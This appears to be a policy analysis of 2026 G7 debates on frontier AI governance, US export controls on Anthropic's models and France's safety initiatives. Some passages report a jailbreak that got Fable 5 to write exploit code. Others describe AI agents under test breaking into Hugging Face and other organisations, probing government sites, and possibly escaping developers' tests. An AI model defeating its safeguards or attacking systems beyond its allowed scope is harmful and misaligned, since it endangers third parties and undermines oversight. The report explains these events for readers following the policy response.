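Axios confirmed a vaguer remark by Amodei, who told the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The Financial Times heard the same phrase from its own sources, according to National Technology's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei tells G7 to ‘resist temptation to splinter’ over AI*, and added that he sympathised with countries trying to keep AI out of the wrong hands. Amodei could call for unity in this way without calling for American leadership, though the two are compatible. The American leadership part of his proposal rests on CNBC's unnamed sources.

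PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) traces the contents of the call to a single "source familiar with the matter", who told CNBC that Amodei had listed several areas for cooperation.

One part of the proposal was structured access to frontier models, in which a developer keeps a model on computers it controls and lets approved users work with it on set conditions. A coalition would have to agree on who qualifies and what they may do, so this part of the proposal closely resembles the trusted partners scheme that the leaders were discussing at the same summit.

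Amodei also suggested trade in chips and other critical components that excludes China. Frontier models need large numbers of advanced chips, so a group of countries that controls the supply can slow a rival's progress. Accounts of the proposal differ. Quartz describes "coordinated limits on chip exports to China", whereas The Indian Express and PYMNTS describe trade among countries that excludes China. Export limits only require members to stop selling certain goods to one country. A trading arrangement could also promise members a supply of chips from one another, which would give smaller allies something in return for joining.

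Amodei also wanted countries to work together on the risks of AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. The reports contain no details of this cooperation, which might range from exchanging warnings to jointly testing models with classified information.

PYMNTS compared the result to "a kind of NATO for AI", which fits Amodei's list better than Hassabis's request. A standards body can be a modest technical organisation that writes and publishes tests, but a coalition that also manages access and the chip trade needs export-control officials and intelligence agencies. Its members would accept American leadership on security as well as on measurement. Press reports called both men's ideas a "coalition", which obscures how much more Amodei was reportedly asking of the allies.

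Both companies stood to gain. Anthropic was still negotiating with the Trump administration over its suspended models. An agreement on access among allies could reopen its foreign markets, and supporting American leadership was unlikely to hurt the negotiations. Google, which owns DeepMind, would find one set of rules cheaper to follow than several. Kirton, writing the day before the lunch, expected the technology firms to want a common approach to avoid eight sets of regulations, one from each G7 member and one from the EU.

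Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) also reads Amodei's warning about splintering as being about the money companies lose when countries regulate differently. It calls Hassabis's proposal "obviously self-serving" but recommends accepting it if governments and civil society help write the standards and somebody can enforce them. Brookings discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors. Still, a company that only wanted uniform technical rules would not welcome the paper's conditions, because they extend to how firms treat competitors and to audits of their conduct.

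### Altman's international forum

An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first of the executives to speak. OpenAI released excerpts of his speech, so accounts of his position depend less on anonymous sources than accounts of Amodei's do. The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026) quotes him telling the leaders not to hand their responsibilities "to AI labs like mine". He said technologists know a lot about AI but "don't have any special wisdom about humanity".

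Altman wanted a forum that would establish "globally accepted standards for testing", provide "expert and impartial analysis of capabilities and risks", and give nations a place to cooperate. Shared tests would let a government in Tokyo or Rome interpret results obtained in California. Impartial analysis would provide the outside check that the Hiroshima reports lack. But in the published excerpts, Altman did not explain who would choose the experts or whether companies would have to give them access to unreleased models.

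PYMNTS wrote that the heads of all three companies had called for a US-led coalition, but the excerpts from Altman's remarks in PYMNTS, The Star and Newsday (2026) do not support this. Altman said that OpenAI was an American company and would obey American law, but that it also recognised "the sovereignty of the democratic nations in this room".

The excerpts are not the whole speech, however, and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, told reporters afterwards that the United States would lead the process, according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). OpenAI seems to have already favoured American leadership on 17 June but left it out of the text it gave to the press. A call for an impartial forum would have been easier for the Europeans to applaud.

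Two weeks later, in the Financial Times of 1 July, Altman himself proposed "a US-led international forum", as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports. The forum would also make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". A country could ignore a forum that only published tests and analysis, but staying out would be harder if membership brought access to the best models. Lehane had hinted at this at Evian when he called standards a "pathway" to continued access.

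| Proposal | What the members would do | American role | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 17 June | Organise access to frontier models; trade in chips and components without China; cooperate on cyber, biological and intelligence risks | Leader | Unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC |
| Hassabis, 17 June | Set standards in cooperation with other democracies | Leader | Remarks that Axios confirmed |
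| Altman, 17 June | Agree on testing standards; obtain impartial analysis; cooperate | Not stated | Excerpts that OpenAI released |
| Altman, 1 July | Agree on standards; obtain impartial analysis; give access to those who follow the rules | Leader | His own article |

Altman also differed from Amodei over China, at least in tone. Lehane described the forum as a place for "the different democratic countries", so China would not have been a founding member. But the precedents Altman cited in July included aviation safety rules and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which began work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. According to SiliconANGLE's summary, he argued that rivals have managed to govern dangerous technologies together. That argument leaves much more room for China to join one day than a chip trade designed to exclude it.

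OpenAI's commercial interest was similar to Anthropic's. It sells its models abroad, and by July it had agreed to offer its upcoming GPT-5.6 models first to partners approved by the US government. A forum with clear rules would make decisions about access more predictable. Altman also presented the forum as a check on his own industry, a "governance mechanism over the labs" that could guard against a commercial race. That would require knowing what the labs were doing. SiliconANGLE points out that this is harder than inspecting an enrichment plant, because developers train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into.

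### How the other leaders responded

Lehane gave the most optimistic account of the leaders' views. He told reporters there was "really a coalescing" among countries and companies around the idea of a forum, and said leaders from outside the United States accepted that Washington "certainly could play the lead role in working to establish" standards. Quartz took this to mean that they "did not dispute American primacy", a stronger claim than Lehane's "could" supports. His account was also secondhand, and he was speaking for the company that had just proposed the forum.

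Carney is the only foreign leader the reports name as agreeing. CNBC's sources said he accepted that the United States could lead a coalition, which became "Canada said yes" in Constantin's headline. Carney's office did not respond to requests for comment. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Carney had likened the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders set up in response to the 2008 financial crisis and which Carney chaired from 2011 to 2018. If that account is right, Carney may have accepted an American initiative without wanting the Americans to run the forum, since the Financial Stability Board is an international body that a Canadian could chair. Canada also depends on American models while trying to build up Cohere, so it had reasons to want both a good relationship with Washington and a seat in the forum.

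In *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, Macron (2026) closed the summit by offering a different arrangement, his platform of democracies for common standards, which would also share information on cybersecurity. He presented it as a step beyond the Global Partnership on AI, did not mention American leadership, and said, "This is exactly what we have agreed upon".

Macron needed the summit to produce something on AI and wanted French users to have access to American models. Newsday reports that he welcomed Washington's recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but criticised its restriction as "strictly nationalist". France would put more money into its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

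According to Reuters, von der Leyen suggested at the lunch that the United States and the EU could lead together on AI, as they had on aviation safety. "We test planes before flying them", she said. She also praised American efforts to make companies release powerful models responsibly. POLITICO noted that she avoided a quarrel over the models Europeans had just lost access to. The EU wants those models, but it has a law that requires developers to evaluate their systems and inform regulators. Under a purely American standard, it would have to change that law or keep a second set of rules.

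Trump said that he had had an "excellent" meeting. He said of AI, "It's both great and could be bad", and added that America was leading China and the rest of the world. By this he meant that America was ahead in AI, not that it would organise a coalition. In the remarks that Axios and POLITICO quote, he neither accepted nor rejected the role that Hassabis had offered his country. He may have seen little to gain from it, since as head of a coalition he would have to consult allies about access that his government could already grant or withhold by itself.

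The strongest public objection came from Mensch. He told POLITICO that a foreign company becomes "unassailable" in other countries by owning and enforcing the standards. In his view, the American firms were saying they would set standards at home and then export them. Mistral competes with those firms and benefits when Europeans distrust them, but rivals are often the first to notice a rule's drawbacks. Victor Riparbelli of Synthesia was more favourable and called standards "the most realistic to agree on".

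Aidan Gomez of Cohere gave a more modest account than Lehane did. He spoke of a "number of proposals" and told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something." His account is consistent with everything the others said in public, but it omits every point on which they differed, including who would lead and whether membership would guarantee access.

### What the leaders put in writing

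Macron listed nine statements that the G7 leaders had adopted unanimously, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none was about AI. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) mentions frontier models in one paragraph.

The leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, while considering productivity and jobs. The ministers had already begun this in May. The leaders also asked the G7's group of financial cyber experts to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", which lets the experts decide how much to do. They encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk more within existing G7 groups.

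*G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, makes this sound firmer. It says the leaders tasked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with "assessing" the effects of frontier models. In the original text, finance ministers are to discuss the subject "in coordination with" financial supervisors, banks and technology companies. The text gives the supervisors no task of their own, requires no assessment and sets no deadline.

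The paragraph does not mention standards or tests for frontier models, a coalition, a forum, a lead country, or who should have access to restricted models. Elsewhere in the same statement, the leaders called on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions", but that passage is about energy. The paragraph also omits Macron's platform of democracies. When he announced it the same day, he said the leaders had agreed to it, but the other six had not formally endorsed it.

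In their call for a safer digital space for minors, the G7 leaders at Evian wrote that research benefits from shared data, impartial evaluations and "common standards" for assessing AI models. The stated purpose is to "objectively evaluate impact on minors' safety", so the passage covers whether a chatbot harms a teenager but not whether a model can break into a bank. Bitter quotes it as an agreement on AI in general. The leaders were also more exacting here than on frontier models, since they asked their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year.

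### After the lunch

Quartz reports that people who described the lunch to The Next Web called it an exchange of views, not a formal negotiation. No government made a binding commitment there. Bitter, writing in mid-July, mentions reports of a US-led coalition that would be formed through a "trusted partner" programme. That would be much narrower than what the executives had asked for, because Washington could choose which foreigners may use American models without agreeing on any tests with them or giving them a say in the choice.

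By the autumn, France, Canada and Britain were each promoting their own design. Canada's choice is the most revealing, because Carney had reportedly agreed to the call for a US-led coalition.

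## American control over access to frontier models

The United States can set terms for its allies without a coalition, because the companies that build most of the leading models are subject to American law. The restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 began with a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June 2026 and lasted 18 days. In September the White House wanted American officials to examine new models before Britain's testers did, and it seems to have secured this with only a request. The allies need these models, so the United States would have a strong bargaining position in any talks on a coalition. But it has acted without notice or published criteria, which gives the allies a reason to doubt its leadership.

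### The order of 12 June

Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying system. Fable 5 was meant for general use and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

The letter came from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and in legal terms it was a licence requirement, though press accounts called it a ban, a suspension or an order from Trump. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes his demand that Anthropic apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export or transfer. He threatened criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Anthropic could in theory have applied for licences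 and kept some foreign customers, but the order took effect at once, and the company said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people.

The requirement extended to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules define foreign nationals as people who are neither citizens nor lawful residents of the United States, along with organisations incorporated elsewhere. The requirement therefore covered a bank in Toronto and a Canadian visiting Boston. Americans also lost access to the models, because Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's other models stayed available.

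Some customers may have been using Fable 5 without knowing it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that sales platforms and coding tools might be sending requests to the models automatically. The firm called the order the first known American export control on a specific frontier model.

### Whether using a model is an export

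Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows the department to tell a company privately that it needs a licence because its product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

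The department had never used these powers in this way. The regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), another law firm's analysis, calls this "without precedent".

It is also doubtful whether using a model counts as an export. The user gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

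The department's best reply would concern distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this. If they do, large-scale access passes on some of the technology. Harvard Law Review finds the reply weak because the regulations don't treat releasing compiled software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though a patient engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

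Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. The department withdrew the controls a week later, which left the court little to strike down. The legal question therefore remains unsettled, and Washington could send another such letter.

### How the restriction ended

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested other models and reported that many weaker ones could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the demonstration.

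Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often than before.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Available to the public | Available to a few Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Withdrawn from everyone | Withdrawn from everyone |
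| 26 June | Still withdrawn | Cleared for listed organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff |
| 30 June | Licence requirement lifted | Licence requirement lifted |
| 1 July | Available worldwide | Access restored, with talks continuing on foreign partners |

The exact conditions are hard to establish. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick wrote in the letter of 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but he did not elaborate. When he lifted the controls on 30 June, he referred to his officials' evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models, in a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had also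 agreed to look for security risks and address them.

Anthropic published four commitments of its own. It would give designated government bodies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks (techniques for getting round safeguards), supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry. Anthropic described the commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so outsiders cannot tell which ones it made in exchange for having the controls lifted.

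The end of the licence requirement did not automatically give foreigners access to Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over Glasswing's international partners. The next day a European Commission spokesman said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about access to Mythos and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), which reproduces an Axios article.

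### The trusted partners scheme

The Straits Times reports that the trusted partners scheme discussed at Evian was meant to let chosen countries or companies use restricted American models to strengthen defences against cyberattacks. The leaders published no criteria for choosing partners and did not say who would choose them.

The name "trusted partners" has caused some confusion because American officials were also using it for other groups. In the executive order of 2 June, trusted partners are organisations that receive a powerful model before its wider release. In Lutnick's letter of 26 June, they are the organisations on an attached list. Anthropic described these as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. An unnamed source told Reuters that there were more than 100, many of them large companies already in Glasswing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic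 resumes limited Mythos 5 rollout after US eases restrictions*.

The choice of partners drew complaints even inside the United States. John Coleman, a lawyer at the free speech organisation FIRE, said nobody knew how the companies had been picked or why others had been left out. Altman, whose company was limiting GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, supported extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A scheme for allies would need clearer rules than this one had, because an excluded foreign company has fewer remedies than an American one, which can sue or ask its senator for help.

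It is unclear whether governments turned the Evian idea into a working scheme. The end of the licence requirement made it less urgent, and allies' access then seems to have depended on separate arrangements. In early June, Anthropic had announced that Glasswing would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The EU sent a delegation to Washington to plan a technology dialogue that would probably include frontier models. Omran Sharaf, a senior official in the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape the controls so that countries apply similar standards, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

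By September, allies' access had narrowed again. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models to Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, which cites Politico. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 and said the model was available only to a set of American organisations.

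### The American rules a coalition would inherit

An American-led coalition would probably start from the arrangements that Washington already has. Apart from export controls, these are voluntary.

| Arrangement | What a developer does | Binding? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements | Hands over models before release | No | A Commerce Department centre tests the models |
| Executive order of 2 June | Gives the government up to 30 days with a powerful model before other partners get it | No | The National Security Agency decides which models qualify |
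| White House accord of 29 September | Sets up internal controls | No | The company's own team, an auditor it hires and a committee of its board |
| Export licence | Seeks permission before giving foreigners access | Yes | The Commerce Department, with the threat of penalties |

The oldest arrangements are the testing agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024 and Microsoft, Google and xAI signed in May 2026. By then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department body that tests the models, had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reports that developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards so that it can see what a model is capable of. This testing is a real outside check, but a developer can still release its model regardless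 of the results.

Trump's executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework and a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers and researchers may see assessments where appropriate, but the order makes no provision for foreign governments. Without access to the test, an ally could hardly adopt a standard based on it.

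Trump also ruled out using the framework to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter telling it to get a licence. This didn't technically breach the order, because Trump's assurance covers only the section it appears in and the letter relied on export law. But Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all called the order an important step, so they had reason to feel misled.

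The accord of 29 September covers how companies control their own models. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place and "will aim" for a board committee to have reviewed their compliance.

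An external auditor is an improvement on the Hiroshima framework, but each company hires its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after promising quite different things. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, which would let officials set one standard for all companies.

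In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. It is to consult groups including AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers and religious organisations, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The Force appears to be the task force that met the signatories in December. It coordinates and follows up on the accord but has no separate rules for companies to follow. The Justice Department has since formed its own task force, which will work with the Force, organise prosecutions over the misuse of AI and advise on new laws, as National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains. The department's task force has targets including foreign states and criminal groups that misuse AI.

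### Allied plans to depend less on American AI

The European Commission published its technology sovereignty package on 3 June, and Canada published its AI strategy a day later. Both came before the Fable order, so neither could have been a response to it. European and Canadian leaders already feared that American companies would follow the White House's wishes at their expense, as Scott (2026) explains in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, and the order gave them a concrete example.

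The European package proposes expanding chip manufacturing and European-owned cloud computing. It also commits to open-source technology, which users can run and alter without depending on one supplier. Von der Leyen said Europe could not risk depending on others for technology that keeps hospitals and energy grids running. The Canadian strategy combines public investment in computing infrastructure with more international alliances. Canada had already formed a Sovereign Tech Alliance with Germany, and in April the Canadian developer Cohere announced it would buy Germany's Aleph Alpha. The EU announced closer cooperation on AI with South Korea on 10 June and signed a digital partnership with Brazil the next day.

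These programmes will take years, and critics told Reuters that Europe was already years behind its American rivals. Meanwhile, the allies kept dealing with Washington. In late June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of minerals and other materials for AI. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would profit from that approach, but Bhadelia's description fits what the governments were doing.

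Macron made a commercial argument out of the same worry, warning that nobody would buy AI that might be switched off. He concluded that it was in Washington's interest to make Mythos more widely available, The Indian Express reports. His argument holds only if customers have an alternative. Moving from Anthropic to OpenAI offers little protection because both are subject to the US government, and the European alternatives are weaker, so most customers will probably keep paying for now.

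Companies may also pay for a second supplier in case they lose access to the first. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their systems depended on frontier models and to prepare for controls on other models. A company with a second supplier can leave the first more easily. Macron is therefore more likely to be right in five years than in one, and only if Europe has produced models good enough to switch to.

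Some members of Congress shared the concern, writing in the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 18 June 2026) that the new use of export controls raised important questions about American competitiveness.

### The American security case

Washington had serious reasons for caution. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Such a tool could greatly speed up attacks on banks and other organisations that run on old, interconnected technology. Fable 5, which is open to the public, uses the same underlying system, so anyone who fully defeated its safeguards might gain much of that capability.

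Officials also feared that the models would reach hostile states. Lutnick's letter mentioned military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Bloomberg wrote that he had given no basis for the restrictions. Both accounts can be true, since Lutnick named a kind of risk but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that he gave no specific details. Each extra customer, even in a friendly country, adds an account that a spy might steal or borrow. Large-scale access also makes distillation easier.

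A model that finds security flaws helps whoever gets it first. A senior official told Politico that the White House wants to examine new models and secure American systems before companies share the models with partners. A Commerce Department spokesman described a broader aim, saying the June measures ensured that America "remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security", according to Fortune (2026).

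The argument about Mythos is the strongest, and Anthropic seems to accept much of it, since it had restricted that model before the government stepped in. The case for withdrawing Fable 5 from ordinary users is weaker. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, was one of those that reproduced the Amazon demonstration. If Chinese users already had a model that could do this, keeping Fable 5 from Canadians did little to stop them. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted Fable 5 restored, so the results are not impartial evidence. But it also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

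A head start of a few weeks for American defenders makes sense, but it gets harder to justify as the delay grows. Allies' systems stay exposed in the meantime, and because they are connected to America's, an attacker who breaches a bank in Frankfurt may also reach American systems. Von der Leyen pointed to this connection at the Evian lunch when she said, "our financial systems are interconnected".

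### Does control strengthen a claim to lead?

The best argument for American leadership is that Washington can get American developers to act. Anthropic had answered the Hiroshima questionnaire mostly with links, but within three weeks of Lutnick's letter it had built a new safeguard and publicly promised the government early access, prompt warnings and computing power. Some of that cooperation was already under way, but no other G7 government could have applied the same pressure to an American developer. A coalition without the United States might write better rules but be unable to make the leading companies follow them.

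Access could also attract allies to a coalition, as Altman recognised in his July proposal, but only if members could count on keeping it. The June order gave them little reason to expect that. It treated citizens of Canada and Japan the same as citizens of China, although the government was worried about Chinese and Russian military intelligence. Lutnick imposed it without warning and set out no test that a developer could pass to get its model back. He could lift the restriction at his own discretion, just as he had imposed it, and the Commerce Department kept the power to restore it. If an American-led coalition worked this way, a member might suddenly lose access even if it had followed every rule.

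Washington could fix much of this without giving up its powers. Mayer Brown suggests that the department identify which technical features make a model dangerous and publish a control based on them, so that developers know in advance when it will apply. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Allies still lack a promise that Washington will treat those who meet published conditions differently from adversaries. Such a promise would require Washington to give up some freedom of action, which Trump's officials have shown little wish to do.

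Britain's experience suggests that a long record of cooperation doesn't guarantee access. Its institute helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch and tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models. But it didn't have access to Mythos 5.1. The American official said Britain had to wait "because they're American companies".

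## France's high-level group and the Paris call

France tried twice in 2026 to get governments to share what they know about the risks of frontier models. Its first plan, a high-level group inside the G7, stalled in October because the United States would not sign a joint statement. On 9 November, Macron instead launched an open declaration, the Paris call for AI safety and security. Six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the US government did not.

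### What the ministers agreed in May

France began with a joint declaration that Washington could accept. The digital ministers adopted it at their meeting of 29 May, in which the United States took part, according to the *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The declaration, G7 (2026), has only one sentence on comparing risk assessments, in which the ministers promised to start discussions aimed at "improving mutual understanding and comparability of AI risk assessment frameworks".

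A risk assessment framework is a plan for deciding how dangerous a model is. It lists the dangers to look for, the tests to run and the results that should lead to extra safeguards. Even careful developers can produce frameworks that are hard to compare. If one sorts hacking ability into two levels and another into four, a regulator who reads that both have a "high-risk" model can't tell whether the models performed alike. With mutual understanding, the regulator could translate one scale into the other. Comparability would also require similar tests. Neither would oblige a developer to accept anyone else's limits.

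The ministers tied the plan to "promoting innovation and driving adoption of AI". They wrote about "secure" AI and used the word "safety" only in the passages on children. However, the British government's page for the *G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Declaration* (2026) lists "AI safety" first among the commitments. Much of the discussion in Paris was also about children, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*.

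The declaration acknowledges that criminals or hostile states could misuse AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It does not mention frontier models by that name, incidents, or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system, all three of which France had written about by October.

### The incidents of the summer

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites.

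The Hugging Face case shows why a government might want a system for reporting incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own report, the company didn't establish until 20 July that agents it was testing had probably carried it out. If the victim had been a hospital in another country, officials there would have spent those four days looking for a human attacker.

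BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) cites such incidents as background to the Paris call. Japan, by contrast, was worried about misuse of AI, one suspected cause of a sharp rise in break-ins to Japanese companies' computers, according to Jiji Press's *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*. Better vetting of customers may stop a criminal from using a model, but it does nothing about an agent that escapes from its developer's own test.

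Macron announced his platform for common standards on 17 June, almost a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The diplomacy was already under way when the incidents made it more urgent.

### Two descriptions of the high-level group

Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the group would test advanced models and share information about their risks and incidents, according to UA.News. The chair's statement of 20 October instead describes a group that would help the G7's separate tracks coordinate, especially during serious, fast-moving events involving a frontier model. This description comes from the Japanese government's provisional translation, which 春夏冬 used.

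If an AI agent broke into a bank's payment system, the national cybersecurity agency would investigate the intrusion, the financial supervisor would need to know whether other banks were at risk, and the foreign ministry would have to consider whether another state was behind it. The digital ministry might be the only one with a contact at the developer. Each has its own G7 channel, but none of the four channels brings them all together. Senior officials from all four could coordinate in one group, comparing what they had heard and agreeing on what to tell the public.

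They could do this only if each government first sorted out its own responsibilities. 春夏冬 points out that Japan would need an arrangement across several ministries before it could send people who would be useful from the start. The other members probably have the same problem.

Testing is a much bigger job because it requires specialists, computing power and access to unreleased models. The G7 has no staff, so a testing group would have to borrow from the national AI security institutes. The chair's statement gives some support to this approach, since it favours building on the work of national bodies and says that developers and independent experts should cooperate voluntarily. Le Hénanff may have meant a group that coordinates the institutes' tests rather than running its own, and a press summary of her testimony could easily have missed the difference. But a government would need to know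 which kind of group was proposed before deciding whether to join.

### What the chair's statement covers

France divided the risks of frontier models into two kinds. The first kind comes from the models themselves and includes security weaknesses and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, where people can no longer direct or stop a system. The second comes from malicious people who use a model for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological capabilities. Only the risk of losing control was new, because the May declaration had already covered design flaws and misuse.

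The ministers also discussed what developers could do to find, assess and reduce these risks at every stage of a model's development. France specified that this includes the time before a model goes into use or onto the market. Testing before release can prevent harm that later monitoring might only detect. For a model that anyone can download, this testing may be the last chance to act, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

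But these are only measures that developers could take, and 春夏冬's account mentions no test that they must run and no result that would delay a release. France wrote that members' domestic approaches were converging, which is partly true. European law requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, and the US government tests many American models before release. The EU and the US agree that models should be tested early, but disagree about whether a developer may refuse.

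France stated that the members need a coordinated and convergent way to identify incidents and share information. *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* reports that the ministers discussed rapid reporting and response when a cyberattack involves advanced AI. To make this work, they would have to define an incident, set a reporting deadline and decide who receives the report. A developer that blocks thousands of suspicious requests a day can't report each one to seven governments, but if the definition covers only successful attacks, the warning may come too late for other targets.

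Jiji Press wrote that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" and to consider common methods for assessing risk. The point about risk assessment is close to what all the members had signed in May. The pledge to strengthen cooperation is hard to treat as an agreement, since the session on AI produced only a chair's statement.

### Why there was no joint statement

Le Hénanff blamed the American request to wait for Washington's own assessment. UA.News does not report what that assessment covers or when it will end.

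The headline of Κουνέλη (2026), *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, uses the word "block", which is stronger than a request to wait. In a body that works by consensus, though, a request to wait has the same effect as a block while the wait lasts.

The White House official who objected to vagueness and bureaucracy pointed to Trump's Super Intelligence Force as the place where American government and industry already work together.

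The complaint about vagueness has some merit, given the two descriptions of the group's job. But proposals often start out vague and become precise through negotiation. If Washington had wanted the group, it could have asked for written terms of reference. Its preference for a national body suggests that clearer terms alone would not have won its support.

The complaint about bureaucracy is weaker. A fifth body does mean more meetings, and officials handling a crisis have little time for them, but a group that met only after a serious incident would add few.

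A simpler explanation is that the United States would gain the least from a group that shared test results. Its officials already see many American models before anyone else does, so they would mostly be giving information to others. They could still learn about attacks on foreign networks, which may be France's best remaining argument, because an agent that breaks into a Japanese company may try an American one a week later.

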